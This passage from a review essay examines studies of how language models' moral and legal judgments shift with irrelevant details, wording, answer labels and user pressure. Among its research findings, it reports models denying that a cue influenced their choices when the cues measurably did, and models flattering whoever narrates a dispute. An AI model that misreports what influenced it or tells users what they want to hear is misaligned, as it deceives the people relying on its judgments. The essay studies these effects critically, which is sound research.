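Models are not formalist about every legal question. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, asked five models from 2025 to set damages in an employment discrimination case and varied only the company's prestige. All five awarded more against the prestigious company, from about 1.6 times as much for ChatGPT 5 Thinking to 3 times as much for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Liu treats prestige as irrelevant, but a prestigious company is probably also richer. Courts may consider a defendant's wealth when they award punitive damages, so the edit may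 have changed a relevant fact too. The study used only one such case and ten valid answers per version, but it suggests that models have more trouble ignoring a detail when they must choose an amount than when a rule determines the answer.

### Whether people should be the standard

All these experiments compare models with people. The least controversial use of this comparison is to check the materials. If people don't respond to a change that usually affects them, as happened with omissions in OffTheRails, the researcher should suspect a flaw in the story before concluding that the model has failed.

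More ambitiously, researchers can treat human responses as the correct ones. This has some appeal when no theory is generally accepted, because people affected by a system's decisions have a claim to see their values reflected in them. A model that reacted to moral facts in ways nobody recognised would also be hard to trust or correct. But the results depend heavily on which people take part and how researchers question them. Students and judges showed opposite patterns when deciding the same appeal. Sympathy swayed one group of federal judges but had no detectable effect on another. People may also weigh facts differently when a survey asks for gut feelings than when it asks for careful thought.

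A model trained to match people's judgments can also pick up influences that those people would disown. Training it to match the 31 judges would teach it to favour sympathetic defendants. If trained on the ratings in OffTheRails, it would learn to rate omissions as slightly worse than acts, a result that the researchers did not predict and that may come from the wording of the stories.

People's behaviour can also differ from their stated principles. Posner suggests that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which present decisions as products of legal reasoning. The judges in the war crimes case wrote such opinions while deciding on other grounds. GPT-4o's decisions were closer to the judges' stated reasons than to what the judges decided. Aligning a model with human judges therefore requires choosing between what judges do and what they are prepared to defend.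 The second seems the better guide because others can examine and challenge it.

Group averages are also hard to compare with a model's answers. When 57% of survey participants would break a rule, many of them may be quite certain but disagree with one another. A model that breaks the rule in 57% of its answers gives conflicting answers to the same question. In the survey by Sauter and Schirmer, people were fairly evenly split, between 30% and 70%, on 60% of the base dilemmas. The recent Claude and GPT models had answers split that evenly on at most 20%. Sauter and Schirmer call this overconfidence, which is a fair criticism if a model presents a contested answer as settled. But if a model answered at random to match the split, it could give opposite advice to two users with the same problem. A model could instead answer consistently and tell both users that people disagree.

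## Experiments that change only irrelevant details or wording

Irrelevant edits are easier to score than relevant ones because the verdict should stay the same, whereas researchers have to decide how far a relevant fact should change it. But they first have to make sure that the edit really is irrelevant. Recent studies have put unrelated stories before moral dilemmas, retold disputes in different words and relabelled the answer options. Several found large changes in verdicts, while one found that models identified much the same moral considerations with or without distractions.

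### Unpleasant stories before a dilemma

Some psychology experiments suggest that trivial details of people's surroundings affect how they treat each other. The smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful, and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models have a similar weakness. The researchers collected 30 short texts and 30 images, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. A pleasant text describes a leisurely breakfast, a neutral one describes untangling hair after a party, and an unpleasant one describes a foul-smelling drunk who grabs "you" by the sleeve. The researchers left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from their usual duties.

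They placed the texts before cases from three datasets:

| Dataset | Cases | The model's task |
|---|---|---|
| MoralChoice | 687 clear cases and 680 ambiguous ones | Choose between two actions |
| Norm Bank | 500 everyday actions | Call the action good, acceptable or wrong |
| Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum | 250 posts | Say who is to blame |

One clear case in MoralChoice offers a choice between helping and ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. Shaw and colleagues didn't sample answers to these cases. They read off the probabilities that the model gave to the two options, and used the pairs in which one action follows a common moral rule and the other breaks it. If p₁ is the probability of the action that follows the rule and p₂ the probability of the action that breaks it, their measure is

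p₁ / (p₁ + p₂).

A model that gives 0.60 to following the rule, 0.20 to breaking it and 0.20 to other words therefore scores 0.75. Reading the probabilities directly avoids the noise of sampling, and the researchers averaged over both orders of the options. These are the scores for the clear cases:

| Model | No added text | Pleasant text | Neutral text | Unpleasant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
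| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The largest change is in Llama, a small model with about 3 billion parameters. Shaw and colleagues describe it as a drop of over 30%, and the table lists it as 29.7 percentage points, or 31% of the starting value.

The unpleasant content caused only part of this drop in Llama's score. A neutral text about someone's hair lowered the score by 20.5 points, and a pleasant story lowered it by about as much, so roughly two thirds of the drop came from adding any story at all. Neutral text slightly raised Qwen's score, so its drop of 12 points came from the unpleasant content. Without the neutral texts, both drops would have seemed to come entirely from the unpleasant content. The neutral texts are not entirely free of emotion, though, since one ends with a student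 leaving a cafeteria "full of anger".

GPT-4.1 lost only about one point in the clear cases. It lost slightly less in the ambiguous cases, where the difference from the version without added text was not statistically significant. Most of its changes on the Reddit posts were not significant either. On Norm Bank, it labeled actions wrong more often after neutral texts (35.5%) than after unpleasant ones (32.8%), so the mood of the text can't explain its answers there.

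The two models look much more alike in log-odds. GPT-4.1's average score in the clear cases fell by about 1.9, and Llama's fell by about 2.5. After an unpleasant text, however, Llama would break a rule in about one in three clear cases, compared with about one in 80 for GPT-4.1.

### Do unpleasant texts make models harsher?

Shaw and colleagues conclude that unpleasant texts generally make models more disapproving of other people. The Norm Bank results for the small models support this. Qwen called 11.9% of actions wrong without added text, 16.9% after neutral texts and 33.1% after unpleasant ones.

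The Reddit results are less clear. Models became somewhat more likely to blame everyone involved, but Qwen also became far less likely to blame the narrator alone. The probability of that verdict fell from 48.5% without added text to 22.1% after neutral texts and 12.4% after unpleasant ones. This 36-point drop favors the narrator and is larger than Llama's drop in the clear cases. Most of it again occurred with neutral text. The way the researchers added the text may be partly responsible, since they put it at the start of the model's instructions, which then continued, "Later, you are a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas".

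Another difficulty is that the MoralChoice prompts make the distraction part of the story. "You" meet the drunk and later face the dilemma, and the prompt asks what you would do. A model could take this as a request to predict what a person in a bad mood would do, much as a simulated shopper's answer can reflect everything that usually goes with a high price. Shaw and colleagues found signs of this when they let Qwen reason before answering, and in one case it wrote that a bad experience with a roommate might influence the user's decision. That may be a sensible prediction, but it would be a poor reason for a model to ignore an injured person.

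On a smaller set of 50 clear cases, unpleasant texts lowered Qwen's score by 7.4 points without reasoning but by only 1.2 points with it. Shaw and colleagues also told the models to ignore morally irrelevant context. Llama's score still fell by 31 points, but Qwen's fell by only 1.8 points instead of 11.9. The researchers describe the biases as deeply embedded, which fits Llama's results better than Qwen's.

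The images had much weaker effects, and unpleasant ones lowered the score by at most about 1.2 points. Shaw and colleagues tested the images on two small models and only on MoralChoice.

The texts hardly affected Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model in the study, but it was practically guessing. It chose the right action in the clear cases about half the time under every condition.

It is also uncertain how far the results apply to other unpleasant texts. The study placed the same ten before every dilemma, and its statistical model allowed for variation between dilemmas but not between texts.

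### Editing disputes from Reddit

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested whether models' verdicts on moral dilemmas changed when the dilemmas were edited. The dilemmas were 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 new versions of each post. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B judged every version once, producing 129,156 judgments. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault, or that the post gave too little information. A verdict counted as flipped if it differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs of the original post.

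| Type of edit | Example | Verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Adds that the weather was unusually warm | 7.5% |
| Persuasion | Adds that most people think the narrator overreacted | 10.8% |
| Viewpoint | Refers to the narrator as "the main person" | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compare these rates with a noise floor of between 4% and 13%, depending on the model, and conclude that the effect of surface edits is mostly noise. But their floor is too high for this comparison. They count a dilemma as unstable whenever three runs of the original did not all agree, but they calculate the flip rate by comparing one new run with the majority verdict. Suppose a model gives one verdict 90% of the time and another 10%. Three runs will not all agree in 27% of cases, but a fourth run will differ from the majority in only 12%. For a model that alternates between two verdicts, the right floor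 is between one third and two thirds of the reported one.

This explains an odd result for DeepSeek, which flipped 8.2% of its verdicts after surface edits despite a reported noise floor of 13.4%. Taken literally, those figures would mean editing a post made the model more consistent. GPT-4.1 flipped 7.3% of its verdicts, well above even its reported floor of 3.9%, so surface edits probably do affect it a little. Some of these edits also removed relevant details, such as the narrator's height, age and weight in a post about body image.

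The flips were concentrated in close cases. If a model's verdict on the original post already varied between runs, an edit was more likely to change it. Verdicts that no one was at fault flipped far more often than verdicts that the other person was at fault. A low average flip rate can therefore hide considerable instability in the disputes where people are most likely to want advice.

### Excuses, confessions and the opinions of friends

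The persuasion edits were meant to influence the verdict. Three pushed blame towards the narrator, who expressed guilt, reported that friends disapproved, or admitted to having behaved this way before. In the other three, the narrator claimed to have done nothing wrong, reported that friends approved, or said that the other person always behaved badly.

Some of these edits add evidence, so the set is not a strict test of invariance. A person who has often overreacted is more likely to have overreacted this time. Friends' opinions are weaker evidence, since the friends may have heard only one side. Yet a report that friends disapproved had the largest effect, raising the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone by 4.3 percentage points.

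Claiming to have done nothing wrong was meant to lower that share but raised it by 1.9 points. In one post, a man makes tea and asks his girlfriend whether she is sure she wants caffeine, which often makes her anxious. She feels judged. Three of the four models originally blamed no one. When the edit replaced his closing question, whether he was the asshole, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", those three models blamed him.

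Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. This would be evidence against the idea that models simply agree with whatever the user seems to believe. But the edit also removed a sign that the man was open to criticism, which could be relevant to how he treated his girlfriend, even though his actions that day were unchanged.

### Whether viewpoint is irrelevant

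The 24.3% figure for changes of viewpoint combines two rewrites. One told the story in the third person and flipped 27.3% of verdicts. The other flipped 21.3% but kept the first person of the original posts. It removed references to Reddit and replaced "Am I the asshole?" with "Am I at fault?" The answer options also changed from the forum's abbreviations to labels such as "At_Fault".

More than a fifth of verdicts flipped without any change in who told the story. The new question differs slightly from the old one, because a driver who accidentally dents a parked car is at fault but not necessarily an asshole. The third-person version also changed the answer labels, so the study can't show how much of that version's 27.3% flip rate came from the change in viewpoint. A cleaner test would retell the post in the third person while keeping the original question and labels.

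Whether viewpoint should matter is also debatable. Retelling a dispute doesn't change what happened, and someone who asks on a friend's behalf should presumably get the same answer as the friend. But a first-person account comes from someone with an interest in the verdict, who may have left out embarrassing details. A third-person narrator seems to have no such interest, so a reader might reasonably take the same statements as established facts. Dafoe and colleagues would say that the versions are not information equivalent, because they lead to different beliefs about the source.

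The viewpoint edits made models less likely to blame either side alone and more likely to blame everyone or no one. If suspicion of the narrator explained the flips, the third-person version should mostly have helped the main character. The instructions for that version specified "clear and neutral language", and a calmer description of both people could produce this pattern without any judgment about who was telling the truth. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that a rewrite can subtly change how the story presents agency, intentions and social distance.

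Their check of the edits also leaves some doubt. Two reviewers read 100 edited dilemmas of all types and agreed that every one preserved the core conflict. But one reviewer noticed unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8, and they agreed on which ones no more often than expected by chance.

### Asking for the verdict differently

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the text fixed and changed how they asked for a verdict. Their usual prompt requested a verdict followed by an explanation. They compared it with three alternatives on 100 unedited dilemmas:

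| Change to the prompt | Verdicts flipped |
|---|---|
| Ask for the explanation first | 22.8% |
| Move the instructions to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Give only the dilemma, with no instructions | 55.0% |

They then used the three alternatives on a larger sample of 1,200 original and edited texts. A model gave the same verdict under all three in only 35.7% of cases.

This figure probably understates the models' consistency. Without instructions, they often gave advice and blamed nobody, so another model had to sort their answers into the verdict categories. When two people checked a sample, this classifier agreed with one on 48% of the answers and with the other on 56%, while the two people agreed with each other on 68%. Some of the apparent flips must be classification errors. Across the three formats that asked for a labelled verdict, each model was fully consistent in 59% to 68% of cases.

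Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's samples don't allow the comparison behind their conclusion that the way of asking matters more than the edits to the story. They chose the 1,200 texts so that each of the four main verdicts was equally common, whereas more than half of the verdicts in the full set blamed the other person. Since those verdicts are unusually stable, the smaller sample has a larger share of close cases and would produce more flips after any change.

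The effects of format are still hard to dismiss, because merely moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, compared with only 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, even though GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when the prompt stayed the same. Allowing models to reason made little difference. Claude was consistent across the three labelled formats in 69% of cases with extended thinking and 68% without it. Reasoning may help a model set aside an unrelated story, as it did for Qwen in the study by Shaw and colleagues, but it may not settle a dispute in which several verdicts are defensible.

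### Labels, yes and no

Relabeling the options can change a model's moral judgments. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined a study in which Kazuhiro Takemoto asked models whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Takemoto had varied features such as the age, sex and number of the potential victims, and reported that the models' preferences largely resembled people's. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the apparent preferences often reversed.

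They also found that some features had appeared more often under one label than the other. A preference for a label can then look like a moral preference. Suppose a model has no view about age but chooses "Case 1" 60% of the time, and choosing "Case 1" spares the younger people in 70% of the scenarios. The model will spare the younger people with probability

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54,

and the older people with probability 0.46. An analyst would find an 8-point preference for youth that doesn't exist. When Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, some models no longer showed significant preferences on several features. The models did much better in cases that involved no real dilemma, where their accuracy stayed high whatever the wording. The models were from 2024 or earlier, but unbalanced labels would distort a test of any model that favours one label.

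Yes–no questions create a similar problem. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder report that models preferred doing nothing over acting more strongly than people did, a tendency called omission bias. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so reversing the wording of a question could reverse their advice.

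Asking about both reporting and keeping quiet separates a model's lean towards answering "no" from its preference between the two actions. Suppose a model favours reporting in 30% of its answers to "Should I report my colleague?" (by saying yes) and in 60% of its answers to "Should I keep quiet?" (by saying no). If the lean towards "no" is equally strong in both, it lowers the first figure by 15 points and raises the second by 15, so the model's underlying support for reporting is 45%. A researcher who asked only the first question would overestimate the model's preference for silence, and one who asked only the second would conclude that it prefers reporting.

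This calculation doesn't remove an omission bias, because reporting is the active choice under both wordings. Detecting that bias requires a comparison case in which doing nothing leads to the report, perhaps because an automatic system will send it unless someone intervenes. An omission bias is also harder to call an error than an effect of the question's form, which has no moral significance, because many moral theories distinguish between causing harm and allowing it.

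### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

*Discerning What Matters* measured whether models could identify the relevant facts, whereas the other studies here measure changes in verdicts. Kilov and colleagues asked six models and a group of lay people to list the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information they would want. Nearly 600 assessors in each of two experiments then compared pairs of answers. The first experiment used 12 published cases. The second used 12 new cases full of irrelevant detail, and several models did worse than lay people on them.

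The researchers converted the comparisons into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, which also ranks chess players from their wins and losses. If two answers have scores a and b, the probability that an assessor prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

The lay answers scored zero. On identifying relevant features, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14 for the published cases and −0.35 for the new ones, so assessors would prefer its answer to the lay answer about 53% of the time for the published cases and 41% for the new ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek also did significantly worse than lay people on the new cases, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did not.

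The decline is real but moderate, and the irrelevant details may not have caused it, because the new cases also described different situations and were absent from the models' training data. Testing each new case with and without the added details would have separated these explanations. The comparison was also harder for the models in both experiments, because the researchers used the best of several lay answers but only the first answer from each model. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people, so the assessors may not have been able to recognise a more expert answer.

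### MORPH-1K

A later study used matched cases and reached a more favourable conclusion. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, created MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 short cases about personal, professional and social life. They tested eight models released between February and April 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model listed the morally relevant features of every case, first without distractions and then with three kinds of noise:

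- One of the 30 texts that Shaw and colleagues had used appeared before the case.
- GPT-5.4 added irrelevant details to the case itself.
- An unrelated conversation between a user and a chatbot came before the case.

The researchers compared the answers by converting each feature into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating how similar the features were. They avoided using another model as a judge because it might have the same weaknesses. For every feature in the noisy answer, they found the closest match in the clean answer and averaged the similarities, then did the same from the clean answer to the noisy one.

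Each model's average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86. For comparison, Kilov and colleagues paired answers about unrelated cases, and the average similarity of these pairs ranged from 0.57 to 0.69. All eight models stayed well above these values under every kind of noise. Qwen2.5 0.5B, a far smaller model included to test the measure, sometimes fell to about 0.61 or below. Kilov and colleagues conclude that noise mostly changes the format of the answers and leaves their moral content intact.

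The comparison with unrelated cases sets a low standard. A more informative baseline would be the similarity between two sets of answers to the same clean case. If that were also about 0.85, the noise would have had no measurable effect, but if it were higher, say 0.95, the noise would have changed the answers. Kilov and colleagues don't report this baseline, so their results rule out a complete loss of moral content but not a partial one.

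An average can also hide the loss of one important feature. Suppose a model lists ten features of a clean case about medical secrets, and noise causes it to omit the patient's lack of consent. If the other nine features have matches with similarity 0.87 and the closest match for consent is 0.60, the average is still 0.84, even though consent may be the fact that should decide the case. The number of features changed significantly in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise. Kilov and colleagues think the models probably divided the same content into more or fewer points, but they acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse to detect a moral change.

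Some of the added details may have been relevant. In one example, Anika wants to pay an agency to look after her ageing relatives, while her father wants the family to share the work. The noisy version adds that she works as a nurse. Her job could affect how much she can contribute at home or how much more caring work it is fair to expect of her. Two experts reviewed 30 of the noisy cases and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant, but a reader could reasonably disagree about this one.

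### Naming the right considerations and choosing well

Shaw and colleagues found large shifts, but the MORPH-1K researchers found stability using the same distracting texts. The experiments differ in several ways.

| | Shaw and colleagues | MORPH-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three with 3 to 4 billion parameters, plus GPT-4.1 | Eight newer models, the smallest with 31 billion parameters |
| Reasoning | None in the main tests | High effort |
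| Place of the text | Part of the same story in MoralChoice | Separated from the case by the question |
| Outcome | Probabilities of choices and verdicts | Similarity of listed features |

The first three differences would all make the newer test easier. GPT-4.1 was already fairly stable in the study by Shaw and colleagues, and reasoning greatly reduced the effect on Qwen. The MORPH-1K prompts also limited the question to the morally relevant features "in the following story", which indicated to the model that the distracting text was not part of the case. These differences might explain the whole conflict.

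The difference in verdicts matters too, because a model can recognise the same considerations in two versions of a case and still weigh them differently. For example, it might list the patient's lack of consent and the brother's distress both times, but reach the opposite verdict after an unpleasant story because it then gives the distress more weight than the lack of consent.

Shaw and colleagues found some evidence of this in the Reddit cases. They used a classifier to measure how strongly the models' explanations appealed to five moral values, including care, fairness and loyalty. The average scores typically changed by less than 2% when the researchers added a text, even where the verdicts changed significantly. But averages over 250 posts could conceal changes in individual explanations. The models also wrote each explanation after giving the verdict, so it may have only justified a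 choice already made.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the outcome measured affects how capable a model appears. Zhu and Lazar returned to MoReBench, in which experts wrote criteria for judging a model's moral analysis of cases. They asked models to write their own criteria, as the experts had, rather than only analyse the cases. They then measured what share of the experts' points each model included.

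| Model | Share included in its criteria | Score of its open-ended analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar argue that earlier studies underestimated models because an open-ended answer doesn't need to mention every consideration the model could name. They also blame the experts' criteria, 44% of which they found too specific by the benchmark's own standards. After GPT-5.4 rewrote these and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes, the average score of the models' open-ended analyses rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. Some increase was to be expected, because more general criteria are easier to satisfy. Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0%, almost the same as the far more capable GPT-5.4 at 89.9%. Small models may reason well about these cases, or the revised test may be too easy to distinguish them from better ones.

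Llama 3.2 3B, whose score fell by almost 30 points when Shaw and colleagues added an unpleasant text, came within 8 points of Claude Opus 4.6 at writing criteria. Yet it was 32 points behind GPT-4.1 at choosing an action after an unpleasant text. It can list most of the experts' considerations and still make poor choices in clear cases when the prompt contains a distraction. A test based on lists could therefore give a good result to a model that makes unreliable decisions. Zhu and Lazar themselves accept that a model may write good criteria and still be swayed by irrelevant framing.

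A forced choice between A and B gives a model no chance to explain that the case is close, and a model that must answer at once may do worse than it would in ordinary use. Which outcome a test should measure depends on the model's role. If a doctor asks the model for a list of considerations and then makes the decision, the main danger is that the model will leave out consent. If the model itself decides whether to release the patient's records, its choice matters more than any list it gives.

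No study here asked the same recent models both to identify the relevant features of a case and to give a verdict. A direct test would give each model the clean and noisy versions of a case, asking for the features in one session and the verdict in another. It would also repeat the clean version to measure how much both answers vary without noise. If the features stayed the same but the verdict changed, the model would have noticed the relevant facts but erred in weighing them or turning them into a decision.

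## Experiments that add pressure towards one answer

Users often tell a model which answer they hope for. Someone asking about the doctor might add, "I'd be so relieved if you said the doctor did nothing wrong." This doesn't change the facts of the disclosure, so a model that changes its verdict has probably given way to pressure. But testing pressure in only one direction doesn't show what kind of weakness the model has. Suppose it approves of the doctor in 50% of runs without the sentence and 65% with it. At least three kinds of model would produce that result, and we can only tell them apart by also testing the opposite plea.

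| Model | Approval after a plea for approval | Approval after a plea for condemnation |
|---|---|---|
| Gives way to any plea | 65% | 35% |
| Gives way only to pleas for approval | 65% | 50% |
| Approves more after any added sentence | 65% | 65% |

The first model is easily swayed but even-handed, the second is biased, and the third reacts to the extra text whatever it asks for.

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) has this problem. It had 20 models act as jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a statement from the defendant asking for sympathy or offering a justification. Most verdicts stayed the same, but 15 of the 20 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, became harsher on average. The emotional appeals may have made defendants seem less credible, or any extra text about the crime may have made the models harsher. The statements also contained evidence,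 since a defendant who says she acted out of fear has admitted to the act. The study included no matching prosecutor's speech for conviction, so its results can't separate these explanations. Some of the changes may also be noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro became more lenient in 7.4% of comparisons and harsher in 7.0%, and rerunning identical prompts might produce similar changes.

### Shift, asymmetry and backfire

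Blandfort and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by running each case without a cue, with a cue favouring option A, and with the same cue favouring option B. In their triage task, a model chooses which of two groups to save. Each group has one to ten members, and the groups differ in age, gender, wealth, nationality or handedness. Each group is the larger one equally often, so a model that always saves more lives and has no other preference will choose each group half the time.

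The researchers used seven kinds of cue. Five are single sentences in the user's message: a personal preference, an emotional appeal, a survey result, a vague rumour about what people prefer, and a claim about what a helpful and thoughtful AI would favour. The sixth is a statement that the model belongs to one group. The seventh is a set of three examples of earlier choices in which the favoured group won despite being smaller.

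Let f₀(d) be the rate at which the model chooses group d without a cue, and f_d(d) the rate when the cue favours d. The shift is

f_d(d) − f₀(d).

The steerability towards d, written s(d), is the same change in log-odds. The asymmetry is s(B) − s(A), which is positive if the model is easier to push towards B than towards A. A cue backfires if s(d) is negative, meaning the model chooses a group less often when the cue favours it.

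GPT-5.2 gave these answers when the user expressed a preference about age:

| Cue | Saved the young | Saved the old |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 42.8% |
| User prefers to save the young | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| User prefers to save the old | 69.9% | 30.1% |

The first cue shifted the model 32.4 percentage points towards the young. The second cue, which was meant to push it towards the old, backfired and shifted it 12.7 points away from them. In log-odds, the effects towards the intended group are about 1.86 and −0.55. With the young as group A and the old as group B, the asymmetry is about −2.4, so the model was much easier to push towards the young.

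Both requests led GPT-5.2 to save more young people, so a researcher who tried only the request to save the young would wrongly conclude that the model does what the user wants. The average increase was about 22.6 points, and the direction of the request shifted it by only about 10 points either way. Blandfort and colleagues also reworded the preference in ten ways. The request to save the old raised the rate of saving the young every time, to between 63% and 78%, so the backfire did not depend on one particular wording.

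### Results on three sets of cases

Blandfort and colleagues tested five models, most of them with and without reasoning, on the triage task and on two existing benchmarks. BBQ contains short stories that suggest a stereotype without supporting it. In one, a grandmother and her grandson try to book a cab, and the question is who was uncomfortable using the phone. The correct answer is that it can't be determined from the story, but the researchers removed that option to force a choice. DailyDilemmas contains everyday problems, such as whether an injured footballer should play in a decisive match. Its cues favour a value such as courage without naming either option.

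| | Triage | BBQ | DailyDilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift, ignoring its direction | 15.0 points | 17.7 points | 12.3 points |
| Average change when rerun without a cue | 1.1 points | 1.7 points | 2.5 points |
| Apparently neutral conditions that yielded more to one side | 44.4% | 39.3% | 8.8% |
| Significant effects that backfired | 17.7% | 10.5% | 0.2% |

The shifts are 5 to 14 times as large as the changes between reruns. In one extreme case on BBQ, DeepSeek V3.2 associated a positive trait with old people 47% of the time without a cue. With a cue, the rate fell to 2% or rose to 95%, depending on which group a helpful and thoughtful AI would supposedly favour.

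The third row covers conditions in which the model's choices without a cue were not detectably different from an even split. About 40% of these on triage and BBQ still showed a significant asymmetry. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the figures were 43.0% and 28.6%. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast chose men and women about equally often without a cue, so a test without cues would have found no gender bias. Telling it that it was male changed nothing, but when told that it was female, it saved the women 99% of the time.

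Some asymmetries are welcome, such as models being easier to push away from a stereotype than towards it. In BBQ questions about negative traits, the models showed a stereotype without any cue, picking the low-income person 68% of the time. Cues towards that answer raised the rate only to 71%, while cues towards the high-income person lowered it to 49%.

DailyDilemmas produced fewer asymmetries and almost no backfires. Its cues were less direct, and its options represented different values, so an impartial model would not necessarily choose each one half the time.

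### Backfires and denied influence

The backfire rates depend heavily on one model. Without reasoning, about three quarters of GPT-5.2's significant effects went against the cue on both triage and BBQ, while almost none of DeepSeek's did. The per-model results imply that GPT-5.2 produced roughly two fifths of the backfires on triage and more than four fifths on BBQ. Whether its successors behave the same way is unknown.

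On triage, cues that opposed a model's existing preference backfired in 26.1% of significant effects, compared with 13.1% for cues that supported it. Adding a sentence to the prompt to correct a biased model may therefore make the bias worse. Rumours, surveys and appeals to what a good AI would do backfired most often. Many of the models' reasoning traces suggest overcorrection. Some models refused to favour Americans, citing concerns about nationalism, and in one case chose to save nine Nigerians instead of ten Americans.

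Blandfort and colleagues then asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, after a sample of their choices, whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them and whether it had. In 78% of the backfire trials, the model identified the cue but answered that it had made no difference. This figure mostly reflects GPT-5.2, because DeepSeek had few backfires, all on triage. In 92% of those trials, DeepSeek answered that the cue had affected its choice.

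The cues changed the choice rates, so some of the denials must be false, but any single denial could be true. When the user preferred to save the old, GPT-5.2 saved the young in 69.9% of trials, compared with 57.2% without the cue. The cue may have changed as few as 18% of those choices to save the young, so a model could truthfully deny its influence in the other 82%. A high denial rate is therefore weaker evidence of false self-reports than it first appears. A better test would check whether denials become rarer as the measured effect grows.

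Reasoning written before the choice may be more informative. In the experiments with biased examples, the effects were large when the model's reasoning said it was following the examples, and the median effect was zero when the reasoning didn't mention them.

### Reasoning weakens some cues and strengthens others

Reasoning reduced the effect of user preferences, emotional appeals and assigned identities by an average of 65% on triage, but by only 5% to 26% on BBQ. It increased the effect of the three examples by 223% on triage and 251% on BBQ. Overall, reasoning made models harder to influence on triage. On BBQ, four models were tested with and without reasoning, and reasoning made three of them easier to influence.

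In the traces, models often dismissed social pressure on principle but treated the examples as clues to a hidden rule, which may explain the result. When the examples favoured rich people, DeepSeek inferred that the task gave priority to the rich. This is often a sensible way to read examples, because people use them to show a model what they want. It becomes dangerous when the examples are past decisions that were biased. A hospital may show a model three old triage decisions only to illustrate the format, but the model could infer a rule from any bias in them.

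### The same conflict told from each side

A person who describes a quarrel tells one side of it, which puts pressure on the listener even without a request. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models agree with whoever tells the story. It used 1,591 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" whose writers the forum had judged not to be at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each conflict from the other person's point of view. Models had to answer that the narrator either was or was not the asshole.

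If a model clears someone whom the forum condemned, its answer may be flattery or may reflect different moral standards from the forum's. Testing both sides of a conflict helps tell these apart, because a model with different standards should favor the same person whoever is narrating. Cheng and colleagues counted the share of conflicts in which a model cleared both narrators. The average for 11 models was 48%, ranging from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama 3 8B. GPT-5 cleared both in 22%.

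This measure still can't distinguish flattery from leniency. Two people can quarrel without either being an asshole, so a model can clear both narrators without contradicting itself. A model that randomly cleared each narrator with 70% probability, regardless of the story, would also clear both in 49% of conflicts.

Another experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests that flattery of the user is only part of the explanation. They rewrote the stories in the third person, so that the user was no longer the narrator. GPT-4o still cleared both people in 35% of conflicts, down from 40%, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 68%, up from 67%. These models were apparently responding to the slant of the story, or were reluctant to blame anyone. Giving the models a neutral account of each conflict and asking about each person would help to distinguish these explanations.

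*Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) found that 52% of the retold stories had lost important details. If the retelling leaves out what the wrongdoer did, a model that clears both narrators may be judging each story correctly. Using only the faithful versions lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on newer models with 1,000 of the pairs. They tested each model through its programming interface, as researchers usually do, and through the consumer app.

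| Model | Cleared both, programming interface | Cleared both, consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

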